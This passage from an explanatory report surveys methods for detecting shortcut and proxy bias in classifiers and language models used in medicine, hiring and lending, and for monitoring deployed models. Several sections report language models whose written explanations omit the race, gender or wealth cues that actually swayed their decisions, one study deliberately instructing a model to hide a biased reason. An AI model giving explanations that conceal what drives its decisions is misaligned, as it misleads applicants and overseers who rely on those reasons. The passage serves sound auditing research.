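On photographs of celebrities, Tokas and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.62 with reference scores, depending on the model, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for concept activation. They acknowledge that this comparison favours their method, because they computed both their own scores and the reference scores by hiding parts of images.

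They therefore added an experiment that did not depend on those reference scores. They put a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, into 0% to 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each level. As more images had a block, the classifier could rely more on the block and ignore the real content. The scores for real concepts, such as hair and glasses, should then fall along with accuracy on images without blocks. For Hide and Seek, the correlation between these scores and that accuracy was 0.85 on the celebrity photographs and 0.82 on a set of everyday scenes. For concept activation it was 0.27 and −0.42, and neither value was statistically significant.

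The experiment supports using the method to warn that a model has stopped using real content, but it does not show that the method can identify the shortcut, because Tokas and colleagues never scored the block itself. A user would have seen the scores for hair and glasses shrink but would have had to find the reason another way.

Tokas and colleagues also used the method on ten models that write captions for photographs of people. They measured how much more probability each model gave to words such as "he" and "man" than to "she" and "woman", and how this changed when they hid one of 79 kinds of object. A tie was among the 20 objects that pushed captions most towards male words in nine of the ten models. A cake was among the 20 that pushed them most towards female words in seven. Some other objects on their lists, such as bottles and umbrellas, reached the top 20 in only six models. If the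 rankings were random and the models unrelated, one or two of the 79 objects would still do that, so the result for ties is much more convincing than the one for umbrellas. Hiding a tie also covers some of the wearer's clothing, which may account for part of the effect.

### Comparing the regions that three models use

A user can't hide a patient's sex in an X-ray as they could hide a tie, because it has no single location and people may be unable to see the signs that a network uses. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (December 2025) proposed a method for such cases, called OSCAR, in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. If a diagnostic model uses sex as a shortcut, it should rely on many of the same regions as a model that predicts sex.

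OSCAR needs three models. One is the model under audit. Another does the same task, but its training data are balanced, so that the diagnosis is about equally common in men and women. The third predicts sex from the balanced data. The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every test image with each of the three models.
2. Divide the images into the same regions, average the attribution within each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
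3. Take each region's median rank over all the images, which gives one rank profile per model.
4. Compute the correlation between the profiles of the audited model and the sex model, after removing what each shares with the balanced model.

The last step gives a partial correlation. Write T, G and B for the profiles of the audited model, the sex model and the balanced model, and r for an ordinary correlation. Then

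partial correlation = [r(T,G) − r(T,B) × r(G,B)] / √{[1 − r(T,B)²] × [1 − r(G,B)²]}

A correlation of 0.6 between the audited model (T) and the sex model (G) isn't necessarily suspicious, because both models and the third model (B) may concentrate on the middle of the image. If r(T,B) is 0.8 and r(G,B) is 0.75, their product is also 0.6, so the partial correlation between T and G, controlling for B, is zero.

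Achara and colleagues tested models that predicted blond hair from celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. They made the training data extremely unbalanced. Of the 10,000 photographs, for example, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women with other hair colours. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. When they made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

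The fall is better evidence than the significance tests reported with the correlations. One of these tests shuffles the regions at random, which treats them as independent. But for the networks used on photographs and X-rays, Grad-CAM produces at most 49 separate values per image, and those images were always divided into more than 49 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore share some of the same information, and the test probably makes a high correlation seem less likely to arise by chance than it is.

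OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the partial correlation. For the celebrity photographs, these included the lower part of the face, which makes sense if the model learned to use gender in place of hair colour. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of such regions inside the network and increased that of regions linked to the real task. For ResNet-50, this raised the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and hair colour from 21% to 75%, while randomly rearranged weights left it at 21% on average. This result supports the claim that the model used those regions. For the X-rays, the same treatment raised the lowest accuracy from 26% to 30% with one network and slightly lowered it with another. The evidence there is still mostly correlational, perhaps because signs of sex and of disease overlap across the chest.

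The method's requirements limit who can use it. The auditor needs suitable training data with group labels, and a hospital that has bought a finished model may have no access to that model's training data. The auditor must also train two more models, and the images must line up so that a given region shows roughly the same part of the face or body in every image.

### Encoding an attribute is not the same as using it

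A check that needs less computation is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from the numbers that the network computes just before its final prediction. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the attribute. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, notes that probes can often recover sensitive attributes. But a probe measures only association, while Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use also requires influence.

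Achara and colleagues ran probes on their biased models and on the balanced ones. The table gives the probe's AUC.

| Task and network | Biased model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans, ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

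In most settings, the balanced models encoded sex or gender almost as strongly as the biased ones, even though they did much better on the combinations that were rare in the biased data. The exception was InceptionV3 on chest X-rays, where balancing reduced the encoding considerably. A monitor that relied on whether a probe succeeded would flag nearly all these models and could barely distinguish the ones with a shortcut.

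### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested whether encoding age affects the fairness of chest X-ray models by varying how strongly the models encoded it. They gave each network two tasks, diagnosing a condition and predicting the patient's age, and varied the effect of the age task on training, from rewarding the network for encoding age to penalising it for doing so. For each of the 125 models they trained, they measured how accurately a probe could predict age and how much the rates of true and false positives varied with age. If models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, that suggests they use age as a shortcut.

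Patients with fluid around the lungs were on average only about three years older than those without it, and the link between encoding and unfairness was weak (a correlation of 0.22 in magnitude). Brown and colleagues then dropped some older patients without the condition and some younger patients with it, which widened the age difference to 11.2 years and raised the correlation to 0.67. When they removed the age difference, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

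The comparison between these data sets clearly shows the difference between encoding age and using it. Brown and colleagues selected models from which a probe could predict age to within about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age among the models trained on balanced data and by 47% among those trained on the biased data, even though both sets of models encoded age about equally well.

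They also tested race in models that detect an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly were less fair, with a correlation of 0.47. Some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so in this case a developer could reduce unfairness without losing accuracy.

The test requires retraining, and it examines a family of related models rather than the deployed one. It also uses a narrower definition of a shortcut. Age can be a legitimate clue to disease, so Brown and colleagues count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

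Their last example is a model that identifies skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and missed far more acne in older patients. The correlation between age encoding and unfairness was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause. But the correlation had a magnitude of 0.18, not much below the 0.22 that they had treated as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. The magnitude is a better guide than the p-value, which researchers can reduce by training more models.

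## Finding shortcuts in text classifiers and language models

A person can see the word "never" in a sentence and rewrite the sentence without it, whereas no single place in a skin photograph shows the patient's age. Counterfactual edits are therefore the main way to look for shortcuts in text. It is hard to choose which of the many possible cues to edit, and to remove one cue without changing anything else.

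### Writing cues as rules

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both steps. Their main test uses natural language inference, in which a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They used a standard dataset called MNLI and two widely used classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. The procedure has five steps:

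1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface cues. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as "the hypothesis contains *never*, *no* or *not*".
2. The program runs every rule on 5,000 training examples. It keeps rules that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
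3. It looks at examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts the cue's label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o edits the cue out of the text while trying to preserve the correct label. The rule confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks the label.
5. The program measures the average change in the classifier's probability for the cue's label.

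A model counts as using a cue if removing the cue lowers that probability by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. GPT-4o proposed 625 rules for MNLI, and the program kept the ten that scored best on association, coverage and precision. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. The table gives five examples. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent, so 1 means no association.

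| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Edited pairs | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
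| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Not shown for either |

The last row does not establish whether BERT uses the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava take it as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses the cue, but removing this cue lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing a negation did. They had only 27 edited pairs for this cue, and they acknowledge that the test was underpowered.

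Three cues that BERT used changed RoBERTa's predictions by less than 3 points on the same edited sentences. Both classifiers had learned from the same data, so an auditor could not have told from the data alone which one used those cues.

### What the edits leave uncertain

The procedure found no shortcuts on film reviews. BERT used none of the five testable cues in one dataset and none of the eight in another, with average changes of only 0.3 and 0.7 points. However, these cues were words such as "terrible" and "superb", which a sentiment classifier would normally use. An edit has to keep a negative review negative, so GPT-4o presumably replaced "terrible" with other negative wording. The result suggests that BERT does not depend on any one of these words, but it comes from a single training run.

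Edits can also change more than the cue. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 98 removed the cue and 94 kept the correct label. For the inference task, only 45 of 50 kept the label, because some edits softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". Part of the measured effect may therefore be a correct response to a change in meaning.

A text often contains several cues, and the program removes them together by default. *UNMASK* credits each cue with the whole joint effect, whereas a Shapley value would divide it among them. The changes in the table are therefore upper limits on what each cue contributes by itself.

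These problems matter most when the cue is a protected attribute. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested classifiers that label online comments as toxic. Removing words for racial or ethnic groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 48.5 points, and removing religious words lowered it by 43.0. The largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are surely real evidence of toxicity. When the program removed only one cue at a time, nine of the ten still counted as used by BERT.

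The rules covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight demographic categories the dataset's creators had annotated, although GPT-4o never saw those annotations. Retraining BERT's last layer on examples balanced by nine of these rules raised its accuracy on the worst combination of group and label from 59% to 72%. A bank could use the same approach to look for cues that nobody had thought to list, but it would miss any cue, such as a topic or a writing style, that does not fit in a simple rule.

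### Editing the network instead of the text

An auditor with access to the network can leave the text alone and change the network's internal activity. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues did this in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using GPT-2, an early language model. Given the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 is more likely to continue with "she" than with "he". Let y be the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises y, and the question is how much of the rise passes through a particular internal unit:

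direct effect = y(text says "man", unit as it was for "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y(text says "nurse", unit as it was for "man") / y("nurse") − 1

If y is 0.2 for the nurse and copying in one unit's value raises it to 0.3, that unit's indirect effect is 0.5, a 50% increase in y. Plečko and Bareinboim used the same direct and indirect effects to split a group gap. Here the unit is the mediator, and the analyst can run the mixed combinations instead of estimating them. Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

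A single unit in a neural network often responds to many unrelated things, which makes its effect hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses such features in a method called SHIFT and demonstrates it on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed using gender alone.

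SHIFT finds the features that most affect the classifier's output. A person then reads examples of text that activates each feature, decides which features are irrelevant to the profession, and sets those to zero. This almost completely removed the classifier's dependence on gender. The person's choices worked about as well as an automatic selection that used gender labels and a balanced dataset, which an auditor may not have. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated version that replaces the person with a probe for gender, so it also needs gender labels.

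Gender is an easy case because biographies contain words such as "she" and "his". The method depends on features that a person can recognise, but a later mortgage experiment showed that a protected attribute may not appear in any particular feature.

### Language models that read CVs

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked general-purpose language models whether to interview job candidates, changing only the names on real CVs to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude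 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

To reduce the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' internal activity. They averaged the activity for prompts about Black and White people and took the difference between the averages as the direction for race, written u (scaled to length 1). They did the same for gender. If v is the network's activity at some point in the text, the edit replaces it with

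v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u measures how far v extends along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If that measure averages 5 for one group and 1 for the other, the edit sets it to 3 for everyone and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. They did this in every layer and for every piece of text.

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. General ability, measured by a standard test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

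The edit also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a college. Candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, had an advantage over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The gap alone would not show that race was the reason, because the colleges differ in other ways too. But Karvonen and Marks had derived the directions from short made-up scenarios unrelated to these colleges, and editing those directions removed most of the gap. This is fairly strong evidence that the models were using the college as a proxy for race.

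Every gap that Karvonen and Marks found was in favour of Black or female candidates, even after they deleted the company's statements about diversity. Other studies have found gaps in different directions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 models and finds that the oldest, GPT-3.5, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Models from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. An auditor who tested only for discrimination against Black candidates would have missed the gaps in the newer models.

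The result also depends on the model's task and on what else changes with the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on estimating salaries for 2,484 CVs. Each CV had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. But the versions also differed in wording. A female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager" where the male version described a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

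Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the CVs and combined each gender's name and pronouns with each gender's wording. The total gap is then exactly the sum of two parts:

gap = effect of name and pronouns + effect of wording

Where the effect of name and pronouns was statistically detectable, it made up a third to three fifths of the gap. The wording raised the male estimate in all eight tested combinations of model and recruiter role. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so attributing the whole gap to gender would be too strong. *Beyond the Name* (2026) rules out one such alternative explanation, differences in languages spoken, by stating the same language skills in all 620 versions of its CVs.

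### When rerunning the model changes the shortlist

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which makes small gaps hard to detect. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times with two recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In an average run, 29.6% of the candidates on Luna's usual five-person shortlists dropped off, compared with 18.3% for Sol.

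Ul Haq and colleagues then added a line to each CV that stated the candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin, or gave a name that suggested it. The added lines had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or ranks. The edits removed 24.5% to 50.0% of shortlisted candidates for Luna and 3.7% to 14.8% for Sol, which they describe as similar to or smaller than the effect of ordinary reruns. However, a rerun rescores every candidate, while the edit test rescored one candidate at a time and kept the others fixed, so the edits should disrupt the shortlist less than a rerun even if a model responded to them a little.

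Without the repeated runs, an auditor might have seen half of a shortlist change after an edit and blamed the edit. A fair test would rescore one unchanged CV at a time and compare the result with an edited CV's. The instability also matters to candidates, who may lose an interview because of which run scored them.

### Neighbourhoods and names in mortgage applications

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the toy lender's postcode problem. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each, keeping the applicant's finances but using data from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then approved or denied both versions.

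Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the edited ones. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

The application listed the neighbourhood's minority percentage, so the models did not have to infer it, as they would from a postcode. Neighbourhood income also changed slightly, because Agarwal and colleagues matched it only to within 10%. The income difference is unlikely to explain a gap of over 20 points, but it could contribute to the smaller gaps.

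*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no such gap from names alone. The two Bank of England researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of made-up applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model approved both groups at similar rates and with similar confidence, but inside the network the average difference between the groups grew through almost all the layers.

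Tripathy and Buckmann then added a multiple of that difference to the network's activity:

new activity = activity + α × (average for Black names − average for White names)

In some middle layers, pushing applications with names from one racial group towards the average for the other reversed nearly all the decisions. This worked mainly in one direction, such as from White names towards the average for Black names, and in another model, Qwen2.5, the opposite direction worked. The researchers conclude that the hidden difference is relevant to decisions and that testing outputs is not enough.

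Real names produce a difference of about α = 1, and at that size the approval rates were equal. Tripathy and Buckmann used values from 5 to 40, so their experiment shows that the model could use the difference if it were much larger, but not that it does so for real applicants. Similarly, a successful probe for age did not show that an X-ray model used age.

A clean test result may not hold after a bank changes the prompt or retrains part of the model. Tripathy and Buckmann produced a consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. They also had another language model revise the prompt until the mortgage model disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names, without openly asking for discrimination. Sparse autoencoders did not help them trace the difference to particular features, so they could not switch off a few features as SHIFT does.

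### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

Reading a language model's explanations of its decisions can miss bias, although it seems a much easier way to monitor the model. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to check explanations in cases where they had already measured a gap, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

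Asking for reasons can still change the decisions. In Karvonen and Marks' experiments, asking for them removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models on CVs with subtle cultural markers and reports that asking for a rationale reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

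In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) scored how closely a model's stated reasons match the factors that affect its answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man for a nursing job 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, but its explanations never cited gender.

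For each concept in a question, such as gender or age, another language model edits the question to change or remove that concept. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y before an edit and p′(y) the probability afterwards. The concept's effect is the average over its edits of

Σ p′(y) × ln[p′(y) / p(y)]

which is zero if the answers do not change. For the swap in the nursing example, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. Matton and colleagues also count how often the explanations cite each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the citation rates, so it is high when a model mostly cites the concepts that matter most.

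The question in the next example is which of two volunteers at a bake sale is "generally incompetent". A low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and a rich man was checking the oven.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
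| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which affected them most. The plain correlation between how much each factor mattered and how often the explanations cited it is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their method also uses data from the other questions to make the estimate more stable. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although its explanations hardly ever cited wealth either.

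Information that a model never cites can have a large effect on its answers for reasons other than prejudice. Both models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, but when the information about wealth was removed, they often chose the man who asked for help. Mentioning a social group seems to have triggered safety training that discourages such judgements. GPT-3.5 also showed bias, since it was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when he was rich. A single faithfulness score cannot distinguish the effect of safety training from bias, so an auditor also has to look at how the answers changed.

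On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. On 30 medical questions, the scores were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively.

### Searching for reasons that models leave out

Matton and colleagues measured concepts that were already in the question. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a wider search. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision. It then edits other applications to add or strengthen each factor in one version and remove or weaken it in another. The search reports a factor if it meets two conditions:

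- The decisions that change mostly change in one direction, by more than chance would explain.
- The model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The reported factors changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group, as in Karvonen and Marks' experiments. Adding a sentence about a minority religion to a loan application raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. The search also found factors that an auditor might not have listed. Two Gemma models approved loan applications more often when they were written in a formal tone, and QwQ-32B accepted job candidates more often when they spoke Spanish.

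To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and either hide or state the reason. The search detected 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones. It can still miss any factor that the first language model does not generate, and its hiring tests covered only software engineering jobs. It also does not determine whether a factor is legitimate. For example, a university might reasonably reward formal writing for its own sake, but a lender should not.

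In some systems, the answer format prevents a model from naming the real reason for its decision. Agarwal and colleagues' models had to choose from nine standard reasons for denying a mortgage, such as debt or credit history. None names the neighbourhood, although "other" could cover it. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the version with the minority neighbourhood. This was true even of Mistral 7B, which had almost no gap in its decisions. The applicant would then have more problems to fix before reapplying, and a monitor that checked only approval rates would not detect this difference.

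The search in Arcuschin and colleagues' study can also miss bias when a model mentions the attribute. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics far more often than the other models in the study. For one factor related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it often described such information as irrelevant. The search counts this as citing the factor, so it would not report a model that named an applicant's race, dismissed it and was influenced by it anyway.

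## Running the monitor on a deployed model

The tests described so far mostly examine a model once, but a lender may use the same model for years. During that time, the lender's applicants and data suppliers change, and the lender may retrain the model on newer records. A model that passed every test at launch can later start to treat groups differently, so a monitor has to repeat some of the tests on live decisions.

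### One monitoring cycle

Suppose the toy lender, which scores applicants with S = 0.6 × P and approves those above 0.5, checks its model every month. For every application, it logs the inputs, score, decision and model version. It then draws a sample to compute attributions for, because an attribution takes far more computation than a score. A simple random sample would contain few people from a small group, so the lender should draw a fixed number from each group and reweight them when it needs an overall average.

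The lender computes attributions for the sample against the same reference data every month. Postcode's marginal score is 0.6 × (P − average P in the reference data), which is 0.30 for an applicant with P = 1 if half the reference data have P = 1. If the lender instead used each month's applicants as the reference data, and the share with P = 1 rose to 70%, the same applicant's score would fall to 0.18, although neither the applicant nor the model had changed.

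The lender has to keep the sign of each score when it compares groups. Postcode's score averages 0.24 in group 1 and −0.24 in group 0, but its average absolute value, a common summary in monitoring tools, is 0.30 in both groups and so wouldn't show the difference.

Comparisons over time are easier to interpret if the model is frozen. With the same model and reference data, an applicant with the same recorded inputs always gets the same attribution, so a change in the average must come from who applies or how the data are recorded. After retraining, the change may also come from the model itself. The lender can separate the effect of retraining from these other changes by running both versions of the model on a fixed set of old applications.

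The monitor raises an alert if a change exceeds some threshold. The cause may be harmless. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists seasonal changes in customers, changes in how data are logged, and updates to another model that supplies an input as possible causes. To check whether postcode affects decisions, the lender can change the postcode on the sampled applications, keep everything else the same, and count how many decisions reverse. For the toy lender, every decision reverses. The lender can also retrain the model without postcode and measure the gap again, which is slower but useful because other inputs may take postcode's place.

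The remedy depends on the cause. If a supplier is sending wrong postcodes, the lender should repair the feed. If retraining made the model rely more on postcode, the lender can go back to the previous version while it trains a better one. It might instead decide that the input is a legitimate reason for the gap, keep the model and record why. If the target is wrong, as it was for the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, the lender has to choose a new one.

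| Step | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log applications and decisions | The live system | Storage and protection of personal data |
| Compute attributions | Permission to run the model many times, and reference data | Computing |
| Compare groups | Group membership of the sampled people | Collecting it |
| Edit applications | Permission to run the model on altered inputs | Staff time to design realistic edits |
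| Retrain | Training data and code | Computing and staff time |

An outside auditor who can only query the model can do everything except retrain it, provided someone supplies the applications and the group labels.

Calculating attributions can take a lot of computing. A model with 20 inputs has about a million possible sets of known inputs, so general-purpose software tries only some of them. With 1,000 sets, 100 rows of reference data and 10,000 sampled applicants, the model has to run a billion times. This is practical for a simple scoring formula but not for a large language model. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* suggests analysing only a fraction of requests to save money. Google doesn't charge for the newest version of its monitor while it is in preview, but customers still pay for the predictions, explanations and storage it uses.

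### Attribution drift in cloud tools

Attribution drift is a change over time in the distribution or ranking of a deployed model's attribution scores. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, measures it by comparing the ranking of inputs in live data with their ranking in the training data. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula, which is called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG:

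NDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here fᵢ is the input in place i of the training ranking, f′ᵢ is the input in place i of the live ranking, and a is an input's score in the training data. First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.50. An unchanged ranking gives an NDCG of 1, and AWS's documentation still specifies an alert when NDCG is below 0.90.

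Suppose a lender's training scores are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for postcode. The denominator of the NDCG is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.79. If postcode rises to first place and income and debt each drop one place, the numerator is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.67, and the NDCG is 0.84.

| Live ranking | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, postcode | 1 | No |
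| Income, postcode, debt | 0.98 | No |
| Debt, income, postcode | 0.91 | No |
| Postcode, income, debt | 0.84 | Yes |

Postcode can therefore overtake debt without causing an alert. The NDCG also uses only the order of the live scores. If postcode rose from 0.20 to 0.32 while income fell to 0.35 and debt was 0.33, postcode would matter almost as much as income, but the NDCG would still be 1. A model that was biased from the start and has not changed also gets 1, because the training ranking already contains the bias.

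The alert is about the ranking as a whole, and AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* confirms that it doesn't show which input caused it. A lender worried about postcode would do better to monitor postcode's own score, which the service also publishes, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*.

These tools are less established than their documentation might suggest. AWS closed its monitoring service to new customers on 30 July 2026, although existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools instead and says they can detect attribution drift, but its instructions cover only changes in inputs and accuracy, and differences in outcomes between groups. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* also offers an attribution drift measure based on NDCG, but as a preview that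 Microsoft does not recommend for production use. Google's newest version, which tracks SHAP values, is also a preview.

The main advantage of monitoring attribution drift is that it needs no record of how cases turned out. In lending, this information may arrive months late, as the Google article *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) points out. Attributions can also reveal a change in how inputs combine, even if each input's distribution stays the same. And because attribution scores can be summed, a lender can track the total for related inputs, such as postcode, city and school district, that might jointly stand in for race.

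However, the attributions can stay the same even when the model starts to fail. In one of Taly and Sato's examples, the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and the model simply outputs the first input. The model is always right in training, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong in deployment, where the second input is always 1. The first input is 1 half the time in both settings, so its attributions do not change. If the second input were 1 only for newcomers to a country, the model would fail all of them without any attribution drift.

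### Comparing groups at each level of the score

Attribution drift compares a model with its own past. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2021), in *FairCanary*, designed a monitor that compares groups with each other and reuses the attributions that a company already computes. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest and divides them into the same number of equal-sized bins. For bin b, the disparity is

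D_b = average score of group 1 in bin b − average score of group 0 in bin b

With ten bins, the lowest tenth of each of the toy lender's groups scores 0 and the highest tenth of each scores 0.6, so the disparity in those two bins is zero. In each of the other eight bins, group 1 scores 0.6 and group 0 scores 0, a disparity of 0.6. The average disparity over all ten bins is 0.48, which equals the ordinary gap.

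The bins are more informative when differences cancel. The lender that switched to S = 0.6 × P − 0.48 × A closed the gap between the two groups' average scores. Its disparity is −0.48 in the lowest and highest bins and 0.12 in the other eight. These disparities average to zero, but the two groups still have very different scores.

To explain a disparity, FairCanary applies Lundberg's comparison of group averages within each bin, so the inputs' contributions add up to D_b. The company can later compare people by age, or by race and sex together, without running the model again, whereas methods that compute Shapley values for the gap itself have to start again for each new pair of groups.

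Ghosh and colleagues tested the monitor on a made-up model that predicted salaries for 20,000 synthetic job seekers a day. On the second day, they simulated a data error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. The disparity went from $156 to −$8,677, and the explanation correctly identified education as the source. Whether a monitor using the four-fifths rule raised an alert would have depended on the salary cut-off. Women were predicted to earn more than $50,000 at 0.99 times the rate of men, more than $100,000 at 0.85 times and more than $200,000 at 0.66 times, so only the $200,000 cut-off would have caused an alert.

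The test shows that the method can trace a simple data error, but the size of the reported drop is puzzling. A fifth of the job seekers were supposed to have postgraduate degrees, each worth $20,000, so the error should have lowered women's average by about $4,000. The test also used only one bin and a model that was fair before the error, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor would find a subtler bias.

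FairCanary can also correct scores automatically by giving each person in the disadvantaged group the score of the person at the same rank in the other group. Ghosh and colleagues consider this justified if bias is known to exist, is the only reasonable explanation for the disparity, and affects everyone in the group equally. A monitor that compares only scores can't establish any of these conditions.

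### Small groups

Any comparison between groups is subject to chance. Suppose a model really approves 50% of one group and 45% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about

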